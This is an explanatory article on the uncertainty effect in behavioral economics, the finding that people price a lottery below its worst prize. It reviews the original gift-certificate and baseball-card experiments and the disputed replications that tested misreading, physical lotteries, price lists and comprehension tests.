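# The Uncertainty Effect and Its Contested Replications

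## What is the uncertainty effect, and how was it found?

The uncertainty effect is the experimental finding that people price a lottery lower, on average, than other people price its worst prize. Gneezy, List and Wu first reported it in *The Uncertainty Effect* (2006). In their best-known experiment, students at the University of Chicago stated the most they would pay for gift certificates from Barnes & Noble, an American bookstore chain. The average was $26.10 for a $50 certificate and $45.00 for a $100 certificate. Other students would pay an average of only $16.12 for a lottery ticket that was certain to yield one of the two certificates, with an even chance of each.

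A buyer of that ticket gets at least the $50 certificate, yet the students priced the ticket 38 percent lower than the certificate. Ordinary caution cannot explain this, because a cautious person may refuse to pay much for the chance of a better prize, but here the lesser prize is guaranteed. The result matters because economists since Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century have used risk aversion to explain much economic behavior, and nearly all their models rule this pattern out. Attempts to repeat the experiment have since produced conflicting results. Mislavsky and Simonsohn, in *When Risk is Weird* (2016), argue that the cause may be the oddness of the purchase rather than its risk.

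### The rule that the result breaks

A risky prospect, or lottery, is an option whose outcome depends on chance, with known prizes and known probabilities. Willingness to pay is the highest price a person says or shows they would pay for something. Gneezy, List and Wu gave the name internality to the requirement that a lottery be worth no less than its worst prize and no more than its best. Let x be the better prize, y the worse one, and p the probability of getting x. Then:

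V(x) ≥ V(x with probability p, otherwise y) ≥ V(y)

The effect is a violation of the right-hand inequality.

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, implies internality in one step. A person attaches a utility u to each prize and values the lottery at the average of those utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

V(lottery) = p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y)

The weights add up to one and neither is negative, so the result lies between u(y) and u(x). In this model, risk aversion means that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. This can bring the lottery's value close to that of the lower-value prize, but never below it. For someone who wants very few books, the $50 certificate might have a utility of 100 and the $100 certificate a utility of 101. The even-chance lottery then has a utility of 100.5, so this person will pay almost nothing extra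 for the chance of the larger certificate, but will still pay at least as much for the ticket as for the $50 certificate.

Prospect theory gives the same answer by a different route. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built it to describe the choices people actually make, including their tendency to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. It replaces the probability p with a decision weight w(p), which lies between zero and one. For two prizes that are both gains:

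V(lottery) = v(y) + w(p)·[v(x) − v(y)]

The bracket is positive because x is the better prize, so the lottery is worth v(y) plus something that cannot be negative. Even a person who gave the better prize a weight of zero would value the lottery at v(y), so distorted probabilities don't help explain a price of $16.12. Gneezy, List and Wu discuss in a footnote a few theories that permit such a price in principle, but the theories economists mostly use do not.

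### Testing the rule with separate groups

Internality concerns how a single person values things, but the experiments used a between-subjects design, in which different people valued the lottery and the sure prize. The group that valued the lottery's worst prize as a sure thing is the baseline condition.

Random assignment makes the comparison informative. Suppose that person i would pay Lᵢ for the lottery and Bᵢ for its worst prize. Internality implies that Lᵢ ≥ Bᵢ for everyone, however much they like books or fear risk, so the population average of Lᵢ cannot be lower than that of Bᵢ. An experimenter who asks each person only one question never sees both values for anybody. But if chance alone determines who gets which question, each group is a fair sample of the same population, and its average estimates the population's average. If the lottery average is lower by more than chance can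 explain, at least some people must hold values that violate internality.

The test doesn't show how many such people there are. A few people who would pay nothing for a lottery ticket could lower the average as much as a small discount applied by everyone. The test also depends on the two groups being alike in fact, as well as in expectation. Rydval, Ortmann and colleagues (2009) point out in *How Certain Is the Uncertainty Effect?*, a replication with students in Prague, that if the baseline group happened to value the certificates more, there could be an apparent violation without any uncertainty effect. This concern is more serious when the groups are smaller.

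### The experiments

Gneezy and colleagues studied more than 1,000 participants in total. They varied the goods, the stakes and how they asked the questions, so that an artifact of one procedure would be unlikely to recur in the others.

The bookstore experiment described above was hypothetical. Participants wrote the highest price they would pay on a paper form, and nobody bought anything. The certificates expired after two weeks, which may be one reason students would pay only about half of face value even for a guaranteed $50 certificate. A weakness of hypothetical questions is that people lose nothing by answering carelessly, and they could conceivably be more careless about a lottery than about a plain gift certificate.

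The real-stakes version addressed this. The experimenters carried out the answers of one participant in each session, or 1 in 20, with real money or goods. To get honest prices, they used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, named after the three researchers who devised it. The participant first states a maximum price, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated maximum, the participant buys at the drawn price. Otherwise, there is no sale. Because the stated price affects whether participants buy but not what they pay, someone who values a certificate at $38 has no reason to state any other price. By stating $45, they would risk having to buy at $42, and by stating $30, they would risk missing a chance to buy at $33.

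Under these conditions, participants were willing to pay about $38 for the $50 certificate and about $28 for the lottery, according to Moon's *Paying for What You'll Like?* (2015). Both prices were about $12 higher than in the hypothetical task, which is unusual because people tend to overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical. The gap between the two groups was $10 in both tasks, so the discount shrank from 38 percent of what participants would pay for the certificate to about 26 percent, but real money did not remove it. The effect appeared even though the instructions also described the lottery as a coin flip, a familiar device.

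Rydval and colleagues cite long-standing doubts about whether the pricing mechanism gives people an incentive to state their true valuations, and they chose a different method for their own replication. Such a flaw could produce the uncertainty effect only if it lowered prices more for people facing a lottery than for people facing a sure prize.

In another experiment, participants chose between $25 in cash and a prize instead of naming a price. The prize was the $50 certificate for some and the lottery for others. A larger share took the cash in the lottery group, even though anyone who prefers the $50 certificate to the cash should also prefer a ticket that yields at least that certificate. Ahler and Sood (2023), in *Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?*, treat this aversion to picking the uncertain option as the core of the original finding. The choice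 task is useful evidence because it avoids the unfamiliar exercise of naming a price, in which people may start from a guess about what such a thing usually costs.

Gneezy, List and Wu then ran tests that did not involve bookstores. In a hypothetical task, one group priced a guaranteed payment of $100 due in a year, and another group priced an even chance of $100 or $200, also due in a year. The average price was about $43.60 for the certain payment and $32.50 for the lottery. The researchers found the same ordering when the good was work effort.

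The last test was a field experiment with experienced traders of baseball cards, who priced either a single card or a lottery with an even chance of a cheaper or a more expensive card. They were willing to pay $52.72 for the cheaper card, $65.02 for the more expensive card and $34.09 for the lottery. The lottery price was 35 percent below the price of its worst prize, about the same proportion as in the hypothetical gift certificate task. The traders knew the cards and bought and sold them regularly, so unfamiliarity with gift certificates or laboratory questionnaires cannot explain the low price they put on the lottery.

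The table lists the pricing tasks. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals, converted to dollars from the percentages of face value that Rydval and colleagues report.

| Task | Worst prize | Average price, worst prize | Average price, lottery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift certificates, hypothetical | $50 certificate | $26.10 (21 to 32) | $16.12 (9 to 23) | $9.98 |
| Gift certificates, real stakes | $50 certificate | $38 (33 to 43) | $28 (20 to 36) | $10 |
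| Payment in one year, hypothetical | $100 | $43.60 (34 to 53) | $32.50 (20 to 45) | $11.10 |
| Baseball cards, field experiment | Cheaper card | $52.72 | $34.09 | $18.63 |

In each of the certificate tasks, the gap of about $10 only just exceeds its margin of error of roughly $9. For the deferred payments, the margin is about $16, which is larger than the gap, so a comparison of averages in that task alone could not have established the effect. The original evidence carries weight because people valued the lottery below its worst prize every time, for quite different goods and whether they named a price or made a choice.

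### Where the violations stop

Gneezy, List and Wu also varied the odds in the hypothetical certificate task. According to Rydval and colleagues, violations occurred when the better certificate had a probability of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, but not when the odds were more unequal. People valued a ticket that was very likely to pay $50, with a small chance of $100, much as the standard theories predict.

If people simply disliked lottery tickets, one would expect the low prices to persist at every probability. They did not, which suggests that people were responding to how uncertain the outcome was, since a two-prize lottery is hardest to predict when the chances are even.

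### The explanation from risk and return

In the standard theories, a person values such a lottery by first working out what each prize is worth to them and then combining those values. Gneezy, List and Wu proposed that people combine the prizes' face values instead. Faced with an even chance of a $50 or a $100 certificate, a person would take the average, $75, consider what a certificate of about that size is worth, and then lower that figure because the outcome is uncertain. The proposal is called a "risk and return" process because investors often judge a share in a similar way, by weighing its expected return against its volatility.

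The students valued a $50 certificate at $26.10 and a $100 certificate at $45.00, so a $75 certificate should be worth about $35.50 to them. To get from there to $16.12, they would have to deduct more than half for uncertainty. The procedure allows a price below $26.10 because the person never considers what the $50 certificate alone would be worth. Neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory includes a separate deduction for uncertainty. Uri Simonsohn later gave the name "direct risk aversion" to the idea that people dislike uncertainty itself.

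The limits on the effect are harder to reconcile with this account than they first appear. Suppose the discount is a fixed multiple k of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely outcomes spread around their average. With a probability p of the $100 certificate, the average face value is 50 + 50p and the standard deviation is 50√(p(1 − p)). The marked-down figure falls below $50 whenever

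k > √(p / (1 − p))

At p = 0.6 that requires k to be above roughly 1.22, but at p = 0.1 anything above one third is enough. As the better prize becomes less likely, the spread shrinks, but the average falls toward $50 even faster, so a smaller discount is enough to bring the value below $50. People who discount steeply enough to violate internality at 0.6 should therefore also violate it at 0.1 and at every probability in between. The participants showed no violation at the more unequal odds. To fit the data, the discount has to be heavy around even odds and fall sharply on either side. Rydval and colleagues attach this condition when they grant that the account could explain the results. The pattern is possible, but an investor's ordinary trade-off between risk and return does not produce it.

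Gneezy, List and Wu think this process requires two features of the experiments. First, the prizes are not immediate cash. A $50 bill needs no valuing, so anyone can see that a lottery over $50 and $100 in cash is worth at least $50. But people have to work out what a gift certificate is worth to them, and the same is true of a payment that arrives in a year, even though it is in dollars. This takes effort and may add to the feeling of uncertainty. Second, separate groups price the certificate and the lottery. A person who has just priced the $50 certificate can use that price as a minimum for the lottery, while a person who sees only the lottery has to think of the minimum unprompted.

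Their own results and earlier ones suggested that neither feature produces violations without the other. This limits the finding to people who see a lottery in isolation and have not yet decided what its prizes are worth to them. It excludes the cash gambles that economists have often used to measure risk attitudes. Many real purchases still fit this description, since shoppers seldom price every possible outcome before deciding whether to make an uncertain purchase.

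The evidence for the process is indirect, because Gneezy, List and Wu recorded people's prices and choices but did not trace the reasoning behind them. The average price of $16.12 is consistent with people starting at $75 and discounting heavily, but also with people thinking the ticket might win nothing.

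## Did participants misunderstand the lottery?

In the hypothetical task, Gneezy, List and Wu offered students a "lottery ticket" with a 50 percent chance at a $50 gift certificate and a 50 percent chance at a $100 one. They meant that the ticket would always yield one of the two. But most lottery tickets win nothing, and a student could think the two chances were separate draws that might both fail. For that student the worst outcome is no certificate, so pricing the ticket far below the $26.10 that others would pay for the $50 certificate is consistent with internality.

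Ortmann, Prokosheva and colleagues raised this objection in *Valuing a Risky Prospect Less than Its Worst Outcome* (2007), a year after the original article. They conjectured that some students thought they had an even chance of winning nothing. These students might have thought that the ticket was for only one of the certificates, without knowing which, or that 50 percent was the chance of winning anything. The students who priced the certificates alone gave an average value of $35.55 across the two. A risk-neutral person who expected to win one of them only half the time would pay half of that, about $17.80. The actual average for the lottery was $16.12. If most students misread the ticket in this way, the mistake could account for nearly all of the discount without any dislike of uncertainty.

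The median prices that Ortmann and colleagues quote from the original experiment are more striking than the averages. Half of the students would pay $5 or less for the ticket, whereas the median for the $50 certificate was $25. The ticket's average of $16.12 therefore combines many prices close to zero with some much higher ones. Prices would split this way if some students thought the ticket might win nothing, but also if some strongly disliked uncertainty.

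The objection also fits the odds at which the effect did and did not occur. Moon describes a reading in which the two chances are independent, so the ticket might pay both certificates, one or neither. On that reading, the chance of getting neither is 25 percent at even odds and 24 percent at 60 to 40, where the violations occurred, but only about 1 percent at 99 to 1, where they did not. The risk and return account can also explain this pattern if people deduct heavily for uncertainty when the odds are close to even.

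To test the objection, Ortmann and colleagues gave 32 students in Prague a Czech translation of the original wording and another 32 a clearer version. The clearer version described a gift certificate worth either 500 or 1,000 Czech crowns, depending on the flip of a fair coin, and did not mention a ticket. Students offered an average of 452 crowns with the original wording and 555 with the clearer version, where 84 percent offered at least 500. Few people would pay more than 500 crowns for a 500-crown certificate, so the researchers concluded that the rewording had all but ruled out a violation, although they had no baseline group to confirm this.

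Their other result is harder to reconcile with the objection. With the original wording, the Prague students offered an average of 90 percent of the smaller certificate's face value, compared with 32 percent in Chicago, and only one of the 32 students in Prague offered less than half. If the wording alone led people to expect nothing, it should have done so in Prague too. Ortmann and colleagues suggest that their students may have been fonder of reading or may have understood the lottery better, and they cannot rule out an effect of the language.

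### Asking participants what the lottery could pay

In *Decision anomalies, experimenter assumptions, and participants' comprehension*, Keren and Willemsen (2009) repeated the hypothetical pricing and choice tasks with several descriptions of the lottery and followed each with a comprehension test. According to Moon, participants had to mark as true or false a statement that they were 100 percent certain to win a book certificate worth at least 50 euros. The correct answer was "true".

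Most people who read a purely verbal description misunderstood the lottery. Rydval and colleagues found that 29 to 43 percent passed a comprehension test after reading the original wording or rewordings that gave the odds only as percentages. When the description involved a coin flip or a spinner wheel, 69 to 87 percent passed. Prices and choices violated internality or failed to support it with the verbal descriptions, but weakly supported it with the coin or the spinner. In every task, the violations seemed to come only from people who had failed the test.

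If the students in Chicago would have passed at similar rates, the original experiment mostly tested how people value a lottery that might pay nothing. However, describing the lottery as a coin flip does not always remove the effect. Gneezy and colleagues did this in their real-stakes task and still found a violation. Rydval and colleagues add that even Keren and Willemsen's clearer versions kept the language of lottery tickets, which may be why up to 31 percent of those participants still failed.

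In a working version of their paper, Rydval and colleagues give 95 percent confidence intervals for one of the experiments. Among participants who passed the test, the interval for the average lottery price ran from 50 to 95 percent of the smaller certificate's face value. The baseline group's interval ran from 45 to 60 percent. The midpoints favor internality, but the lottery interval is so wide that people who understood the lottery may still have discounted it modestly. These figures come from Keren and Willemsen's article as it stood in 2008. The journal put the article online that November and issued a notice correcting an error in April 2009, which may have changed the figures.

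### Why dropping people who fail can mislead

Only the lottery group took the comprehension test, because people pricing a plain gift certificate had no lottery to understand. Uri Simonsohn, a behavioral scientist who defended the uncertainty effect at the time, objected that dropping people from only one group introduces a bias. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but people who pass the test may value the prizes more or less than those who fail it.

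An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of the students love books, would pay $40 for a $50 certificate and read instructions closely, while the other half would pay $12 and skim the instructions. Every student values the lottery a quarter less than the certificate. The baseline group then averages $26 and the lottery group averages $19.50. If the experimenter drops the skimmers from the lottery group alone, its average rises to $30, which is above the baseline. The violation disappears from the averages even though every student still shows it. The bias could also run the other way, for instance if the careful readers cared less about books than the skimmers did.

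The criticism applies to the claim that violations came only from people who failed the test, but not to the comparison between descriptions, provided that the comparison includes everyone. If participants are randomly assigned to read about a coin flip or to read only percentages, any difference in average prices comes from the description. Keren and Willemsen's better evidence is therefore that the coin and spinner descriptions restored internality overall, although this alone cannot establish that better understanding was the reason.

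Simonsohn's other criticism was that the true-or-false statement was confusing. A participant might understand the lottery but misread a sentence about being 100 percent certain to win "at least" a given amount, and the test would then overcount the people who had misunderstood the lottery.

### Simonsohn's replication

Simonsohn published two experiments of his own in *Direct Risk Aversion* (2009). The first tested a different explanation, that a $50 certificate may look less attractive next to a $100 one. In the original study, people who priced the lottery read about both certificates, while people in the baseline condition read only about the $50 one. Moon cites an experiment by the psychologist Christopher Hsee in which people would pay less for a dictionary when they saw it beside a better one than when they saw it alone. If the same thing happened to the $50 certificate, the lottery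 group valued it less than the baseline group did, which might explain the low price they gave the ticket.

Simonsohn removed the difference by having the baseline group price both certificates. He paired bookstore certificates with restaurant certificates in various combinations, and reworded the instructions slightly to make the lottery clearer. According to Rydval and colleagues, the results violated internality for every pair, in most cases strongly. Overall, Simonsohn estimated that people valued the lotteries 35 percent below the worse prize, close to the 38 percent discount in the original hypothetical task. Awareness of the better prize therefore cannot explain the effect.

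In the second experiment, participants priced a lottery over bookstore certificates and then took one of two comprehension tests. Of those who took Keren and Willemsen's test, 79 percent passed. The others had to pick the lowest amount the lottery could pay from a list of amounts from $0 to $250 in steps of $25, and 92 percent picked correctly. Moon reports that nobody chose $0. This is direct evidence against the idea that participants thought they might win nothing, since even those who answered incorrectly chose a positive amount.

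The gap between 79 and 92 percent supports Simonsohn's complaint about the true-or-false statement. Rydval and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the two tests are logically equivalent but that people may respond to them differently. A direct question about the lowest prize may lead someone to work out an answer they had not considered when they named a price. Both tests came after the pricing question, so they measure what participants could work out by the end of the experiment, which may be more than they understood at the start.

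It is also unclear which instructions these participants read. Simonsohn writes in the abstract of *Direct Risk Aversion* that most participants understood the instructions from the original study, but Rydval and colleagues write that he adapted the reworded instructions from his first experiment. If so, the high pass rates are for a clearer text and do not show how many of the Chicago students understood theirs.

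Their main objection is that Simonsohn did not ask anyone in the second experiment to price the worse certificate alone, so nobody can tell whether its participants violated internality. He relied instead on how their lottery prices related to the prices they had earlier put on a payment due in one year. Rydval and colleagues see no reason for the two to be related, and reject the conclusions he drew from the comparison. Moon nevertheless reports that the effect persisted among people who passed the multiple-choice test, a claim that depends on the disputed comparison because there is no baseline price.

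Rydval and colleagues still accept that the two experiments together cast some doubt on the objection, because the first produced large violations and nearly everyone in the second understood a similar lottery. How much doubt they cast depends on how many people showed the effect.

### How many people must show the effect

Simonsohn concluded that at least 62 percent of participants valued the lottery below its worse prize, although each participant had priced only one of the two. He calculated this minimum by comparing the whole distributions of prices in the two groups, not just the averages.

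Suppose 70 percent of the lottery group name $25 or less for the lottery, while only 20 percent of the baseline group name $25 or less for the certificate. Random assignment implies that about the same percentages would hold if everyone in the population priced both items. At most 20 percent would then pay $25 or less for both, so at least 50 percent must value the lottery at $25 or less and the certificate at more than $25.

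The same argument works at any price t. Let F_L(t) be the share of the lottery group who name a price of t or less, and F_B(t) the corresponding share of the baseline group. Then:

share who value the lottery below the certificate ≥ F_L(t) − F_B(t)

The researcher looks for the price at which the difference between the two distributions is largest, because that gives the highest minimum for the share of people who value the lottery below the certificate. The true share may be much higher. If everybody valued the lottery one dollar below the certificate, the true share would be 100 percent, but the two distributions would almost coincide and the minimum would be small.

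Even if nobody showed the effect, chance would usually make the lottery group's share exceed the baseline group's at some price, and the researcher picks the largest difference. A positive minimum therefore needs a significance test. In *When Risk is Weird*, Mislavsky and Simonsohn report a later experiment with about 60 people in each group, in which the minimum share was 19.7 percent but not statistically distinguishable from zero. A minimum of 62 percent is much harder to attribute to chance.

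Simonsohn's pass rates can be used to adjust his minimum for misreading. Suppose that 8 percent of the participants in his first experiment misread the lottery, the same share that failed the multiple-choice test in the second. Even if all of them priced it too low for that reason, at least 54 percent of participants understood the lottery and still valued it below the worse prize. If 21 percent misread it, as the true-or-false test would suggest, the minimum is 41 percent. But 57 to 71 percent of the people who read Keren and Willemsen's verbal descriptions failed the test, and misreading at that rate could account for all or nearly all of the violations. The disagreement therefore depends largely on which pass rate applies to the experiments that found the effect.

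Comparing distributions can also reveal violations that averages conceal. Suppose that everyone would pay $26 for the certificate, half would pay $35 for the lottery and the other half would pay $17. The lottery and the certificate both average $26, yet half of the people violate internality. Gideon Keren shared his study's raw data with Mislavsky and Simonsohn, who found such a pattern. *When Risk is Weird* reports that a "substantial share" of participants showed the effect even where the average prices did not, but it does not give the percentage. This finding weakens the claim that Keren and Willemsen's clearer descriptions eliminated the effect. It does not settle whether participants understood the lottery, because those who gave low prices may also be the ones who misread it.

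### Spelling out the minimum prize

A simpler approach is to tell people what the lottery guarantees and see whether their choices change. Ahler and Sood did this in two larger online surveys. They used the original choice between $25 in cash and a prize, but replaced the bookstore certificates with Amazon gift cards. They randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the prize. The table shows the percentage who took the cash.

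| Prize offered as an alternative to cash | Lucid, hypothetical | Prolific, hypothetical | Prolific, real bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gift card, equal to the lottery's worst prize | 36.5 | 24 | 64 |
| Lottery | 61.5 | 40 | 48 (as a coin toss) |
| Lottery, with the minimum prize spelled out | 44.7 | – | – |
| Lottery, in natural frequencies | – | 21 | – |
| Lottery, after a question about its lowest prize | – | – | 54 |

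The first survey, on the online panel Lucid, had 674 respondents after Ahler and Sood excluded those who failed an attention check. With the basic wording, the cash was 25 percentage points more popular when the alternative was the lottery than when it was the sure card. By the same reasoning as before, at least a quarter of respondents must have preferred the sure card to the cash but the cash to the lottery, allowing for sampling error. General inattention is unlikely to explain this effect, because everyone in the analysis had read at least one other question carefully.

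Adding one sentence that guaranteed at least a $50 gift card removed about two-thirds of the difference. The remaining 8 points could be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is between 5 and 6 points. Ahler and Sood conclude that unclear wording may explain a significant portion of the effect.

The result does not prove that people had misread the original version. Someone can say, when asked, that the lottery pays at least $50, yet not think of it when choosing. Gneezy, List and Wu's risk and return account depends on such people. The added sentence would correct a misreading, but it would also draw these people's attention to the minimum. Either way, the dislike of the lottery was not a settled preference, because a reminder of a fact already implied by the offer changed many choices.

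The second survey, on the recruitment platform Prolific, had 814 respondents after a similar check. The effect appeared again, with 40 percent taking the cash over the lottery and 24 percent taking it over the sure card. It disappeared when Ahler and Sood described the odds in natural frequencies, which are counts of people instead of percentages. They wrote that 50 of every 100 players would win a $50 card and "the other 50" would win a $100 card, which makes it clear that every player wins something. Only 21 percent took the cash over this lottery. However, this version also introduced the prize as a gift card whose value a lottery would decide, much as the clearer Prague wording had, so the frequencies may not be the only reason the effect disappeared.

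Later in the same survey, Ahler and Sood offered respondents a real bonus, with all the amounts cut to a hundredth. Respondents chose between 25 cents in cash and either a sure 50-cent gift card or a lottery over cards worth 50 cents and $1. This time more people took the cash over the sure card (64 percent) than over the lottery (48 percent), as the standard theories predict. But the lottery was now a gift card whose value depended on a virtual coin toss, and respondents had already faced a similar hypothetical choice. Another group read about percentage chances, after being asked for the lowest amount a lottery over $50 and $100 could pay. In that group 54 percent took the cash, again below the 64 percent for the sure card. Real payment may have removed the effect, but so may the clearer wording, the prompt to think about the minimum, or the tiny stakes.

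## Does the effect survive a physical lottery, real payment or another measure of value?

Even the clearest wording leaves people to imagine the lottery, so Rydval and colleagues showed it to them. In December 2008 they repeated three of the original pricing tasks with 150 students from various Prague universities. The experimenter put two bookstore gift certificates, identical except for face value, into a bag and demonstrated how someone would draw one at random. The students then stated what they would pay for a draw. After seeing the demonstration, they would have found it hard to believe that a draw might yield nothing.

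The students also learned more about the goods than participants in the original experiments did. They inspected the certificates and were told that they could use them for three months, in the store or online, to buy books, films, music, maps and stationery, and that the store would not give change. The extra information matters because Gneezy, List and Wu thought the effect depended partly on people not having worked out how much they valued the prizes.

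### Prices for a draw from a bag

In the hypothetical task, the certificates were worth 500 and 1,000 Czech crowns (about $25 and $50), and the students named their highest price, as in Chicago. In the real-stakes task, the amounts were 200 and 400 crowns, and a price list replaced the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. Most students received 400 crowns for taking part and a list of 20 prices, from 20 to 400 crowns. They circled "yes" or "no" beside each price to show whether they would pay it. Each student drew a numbered card to select one row. Those who had circled "yes" in that row paid the price and received the certificate or the lottery, and the others kept their money. Because any row could be selected, students did best by answering every row honestly. The experimenters carried out every student's decision, compared with 1 in 20 in the original real-stakes task.

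For the third task, the same students priced a hypothetical payment due in one year. They did not know about this task in advance. The table gives average prices as percentages of the worst prize's face value, with 95 percent confidence intervals and group sizes for Prague.

| Task | Original, sure prize | Original, lottery | Prague, sure prize | Prague, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift certificates, hypothetical | 52 | 32 | 69 (59 to 79; 15 people) | 88 (74 to 102; 26 people) |
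| Gift certificates, real stakes | 76 | 56 | 63 (57 to 70; 53 people) | 84 (75 to 93; 53 people) |
| Payment in one year, hypothetical | 44 | 33 | 48 (42 to 55; 70 people) | 79 (70 to 88; 80 people) |

In Prague, participants valued the lottery above its worst prize in all three tasks, by 19 to 31 percentage points, and chance is unlikely to explain any of these differences. The hypothetical certificate task had only 41 participants, and Rydval and colleagues warn against overinterpreting its result. They regard the real-stakes task as their strongest evidence.

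A price list can influence answers if people tend to choose prices near the middle. To check this, the researchers gave some of the lottery group a list with lower prices in the middle, and some of the baseline group a shorter list that stopped at 200 crowns. The comparison most favorable to the uncertainty effect is between the lottery group with the lower list and the baseline group with the full list. The lottery figure was still higher, at 79 percent compared with 67 percent, but the difference is only borderline statistically significant because that lottery group had just 18 people.

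Simonsohn's method of comparing whole distributions can also give the minimum share of people who valued the lottery above the worse certificate, the opposite of the uncertainty effect. In the real-stakes task, the largest gap between the two distributions was 45 percentage points, so at least 45 percent of these students must have done so, allowing for sampling error. The rest may have valued the two equally, or some of them may have shown the uncertainty effect without lowering the average enough for it to appear.

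### Why Prague and Chicago differ

The Prague students valued the sure prizes roughly as much as the original participants did. They priced the certificate somewhat higher in one task and somewhat lower in the other, and they priced the deferred payment about the same. Their lottery prices, however, differed from the original ones by 28 to 56 percentage points. A greater fondness for books in Prague, which Ortmann and colleagues had suggested after their first experiment, cannot explain this pattern, because it should have raised the price of the certificate as well as the price of the lottery.

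The bag may not have removed the effect in Prague, because the original wording may not have produced it there. In the earlier 2007 experiment, students given the original wording offered an average of 90 percent of face value, about the same as the 88 percent that others later offered for a draw from the bag. That experiment had no baseline group, so nobody can be certain whether the original wording produced a violation. If those students valued the sure certificate at anything like the 69 percent recorded in 2008, it did not. The 2007 certificates expired after two weeks instead of three months, which should have made them worth less, if anything.

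In Prague, the clearer wording raised the share of students who offered at least the smaller certificate's face value from 53 to 84 percent. But it also produced a higher average (111 percent) than the bag did. Rydval and colleagues could not rule out that the clearer wording had itself caused some misunderstanding, which was one reason they turned to a physical lottery.

Moon instead points to the price list, and reports that Simonsohn found in unpublished work that price lists eliminate the effect, perhaps because they encourage analytical thinking and make it easier to notice when one option is worse than another in every respect. This might explain the real-stakes result, but it cannot explain the hypothetical one, because those students named a price without a list. The same 41 people then priced the deferred payment, still without having seen a list, and again valued the lottery more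 highly, at 86 percent of face value against 61 percent.

The language, bookstore, period of validity and students also differed from the original. Rydval and colleagues decline to say which difference was responsible, and they neither claim nor rule out that misreading caused the original violations. Their results show that people who can see the lottery and know the goods do not necessarily undervalue it. Testing whether seeing the lottery makes the difference would require comparing the bag with the original wording in a population that shows the effect.

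### Asking the same people about the prize and the lottery

Having each person price both a lottery and its prizes can reveal a minority who undervalue lotteries, even when group averages hide them. Rydval and colleagues describe an online experiment of this kind, published by Doron Sonsino in 2008. Participants first bid for three gifts: a luxury weekend, a gourmet dinner, and a choice of fine wine or chocolate. They then bid for lotteries over pairs of these gifts, with their earlier bids in view. Sonsino used Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid one's true value. Each auction had about a 5 percent chance of being carried out for real.

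In almost 12 percent of cases, participants bid less for a lottery than they had bid for either of its prizes, and 27 percent of participants did so at least once. Gneezy, List and Wu's account predicts no such violations by people who have already priced the prizes. The violations also became more frequent as the better prize became less likely, whereas in the original certificate task they occurred only near even odds.

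Ordinary mistakes could produce such a pattern. Suppose someone values the dinner at $100, the weekend at $300 and each lottery at its expected value. A lottery with a 10 percent chance of the weekend is then worth $120, and one with a 90 percent chance is worth $280. A bid $25 too low violates internality in the first case but not the second. Such errors largely cancel out when an experimenter compares two groups' averages, but they add up when the experimenter counts individual violations.

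If mistakes were the whole explanation, one might also expect many bids above the value of the better prize, but these made up only 0.75 percent of observations. The imbalance is evidence of something more than random error, but it is not conclusive, because cautious people value a lottery closer to its worst prize than to its best. Their mistakes will therefore more often produce bids below the value of the worse prize than above that of the better one.

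Sonsino also showed participants an example of a violation and asked those who could imagine behaving that way to choose one of three reasons. "Aversion to lotteries" was the most popular, ahead of "noise distraction" and "other explanations". This is weak evidence about motives because the list was so short. Rydval and colleagues add that bidding on one item after another may have affected the later bids, and that some participants may have misunderstood the lengthy description of the draw.

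### Lotteries over cash

Gneezy, List and Wu did not expect violations with immediate cash. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, nevertheless found something similar among 76 students in San Diego. They measured the value of each lottery by asking what chance of winning the better prize, with nothing otherwise, would be equally attractive. Let x be the better prize, y the worse one and p the probability of x. If q is the equally attractive chance of x, and the utility of nothing is zero, expected utility theory implies:

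q·u(x) = p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y)

As p rises from zero, q should rise in a straight line. In particular, a student should never give a higher q for a certain $10 than for a lottery with a 95 percent chance of $10 and a 5 percent chance of $30. The students valued 24 prospects by working through lists of choices between two options, and each received the outcome of one randomly selected choice in cash.

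The straight line fitted well until the worse prize became nearly certain. Andreoni and Sprenger found that 29 of the 76 students (38 percent) ranked the sure smaller prize above a lottery with a 95 percent chance of that prize and a 5 percent chance of the larger one at least once in three opportunities. Such reversals occurred in 17.5 percent of these comparisons, against 4.3 percent of comparisons in which neither option was certain. That contrast overstates the role of certainty, since options that are nearly alike are the easiest to rank wrongly. Across all comparisons that involved a sure prize, including those with very different lotteries, the rate was 9.7 percent, still more than double the rate when neither option was certain. Andreoni and Sprenger attribute the higher rate to a special preference for certainty.

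The effect is weaker in the averages. The students as a group valued the sure amount above the near-certain lottery only when the prizes were $10 and $30, and the difference in q was less than half a percentage point. The measure is also indirect, because nobody chose between the sure amount and the lottery. Andreoni and Sprenger expect that fewer people would prefer the sure amount, which is the worse option, if they saw the two side by side.

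### Prices, ratings and choices

If people undervalue a lottery because they dislike it, they should also give it a low rating. In an online study for a doctoral dissertation, Moon asked 303 people to watch trailers for two films and say which they would rather see. Each person then said how much they would pay for the preferred film, the other film, or a lottery ticket that was certain to yield a ticket to one of them, with even chances. They also rated how much they expected to enjoy the film, from 1 to 7.

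| Prospect | Average price | Expected enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Less preferred film | $5.14 | 3.83 |
| Preferred film | $7.94 | 5.58 |
| Lottery over the two | $2.56 | 5.34 |

The lottery's price was half that of the less preferred film, but people expected to enjoy its outcome almost as much as the preferred film. The midpoint of the two films' ratings is 4.7, so they seem to have been optimistic about the draw.

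Moon takes the ratings as evidence against both a dislike of uncertainty and a misreading of the lottery. They are weaker evidence against a misreading, because participants rated how much they would enjoy "the movie", which implies that they would see one. Someone who thought the ticket might win nothing could give it a low price and still rate the film highly.

A larger study of 1,006 people provides better evidence that misreading doesn't explain the effect. People would pay an average of $5.77 for a sure ticket to the less preferred film, but only $3.06 for a lottery with a 99 percent chance of that ticket and a 1 percent chance of a ticket to the other film. The original experiment found no violation at such odds. The lottery involved almost no uncertainty, and even someone who mistook the two chances for separate draws would see only about a 1 percent risk of winning nothing. Something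 other than the amount of risk seems to have lowered the price.

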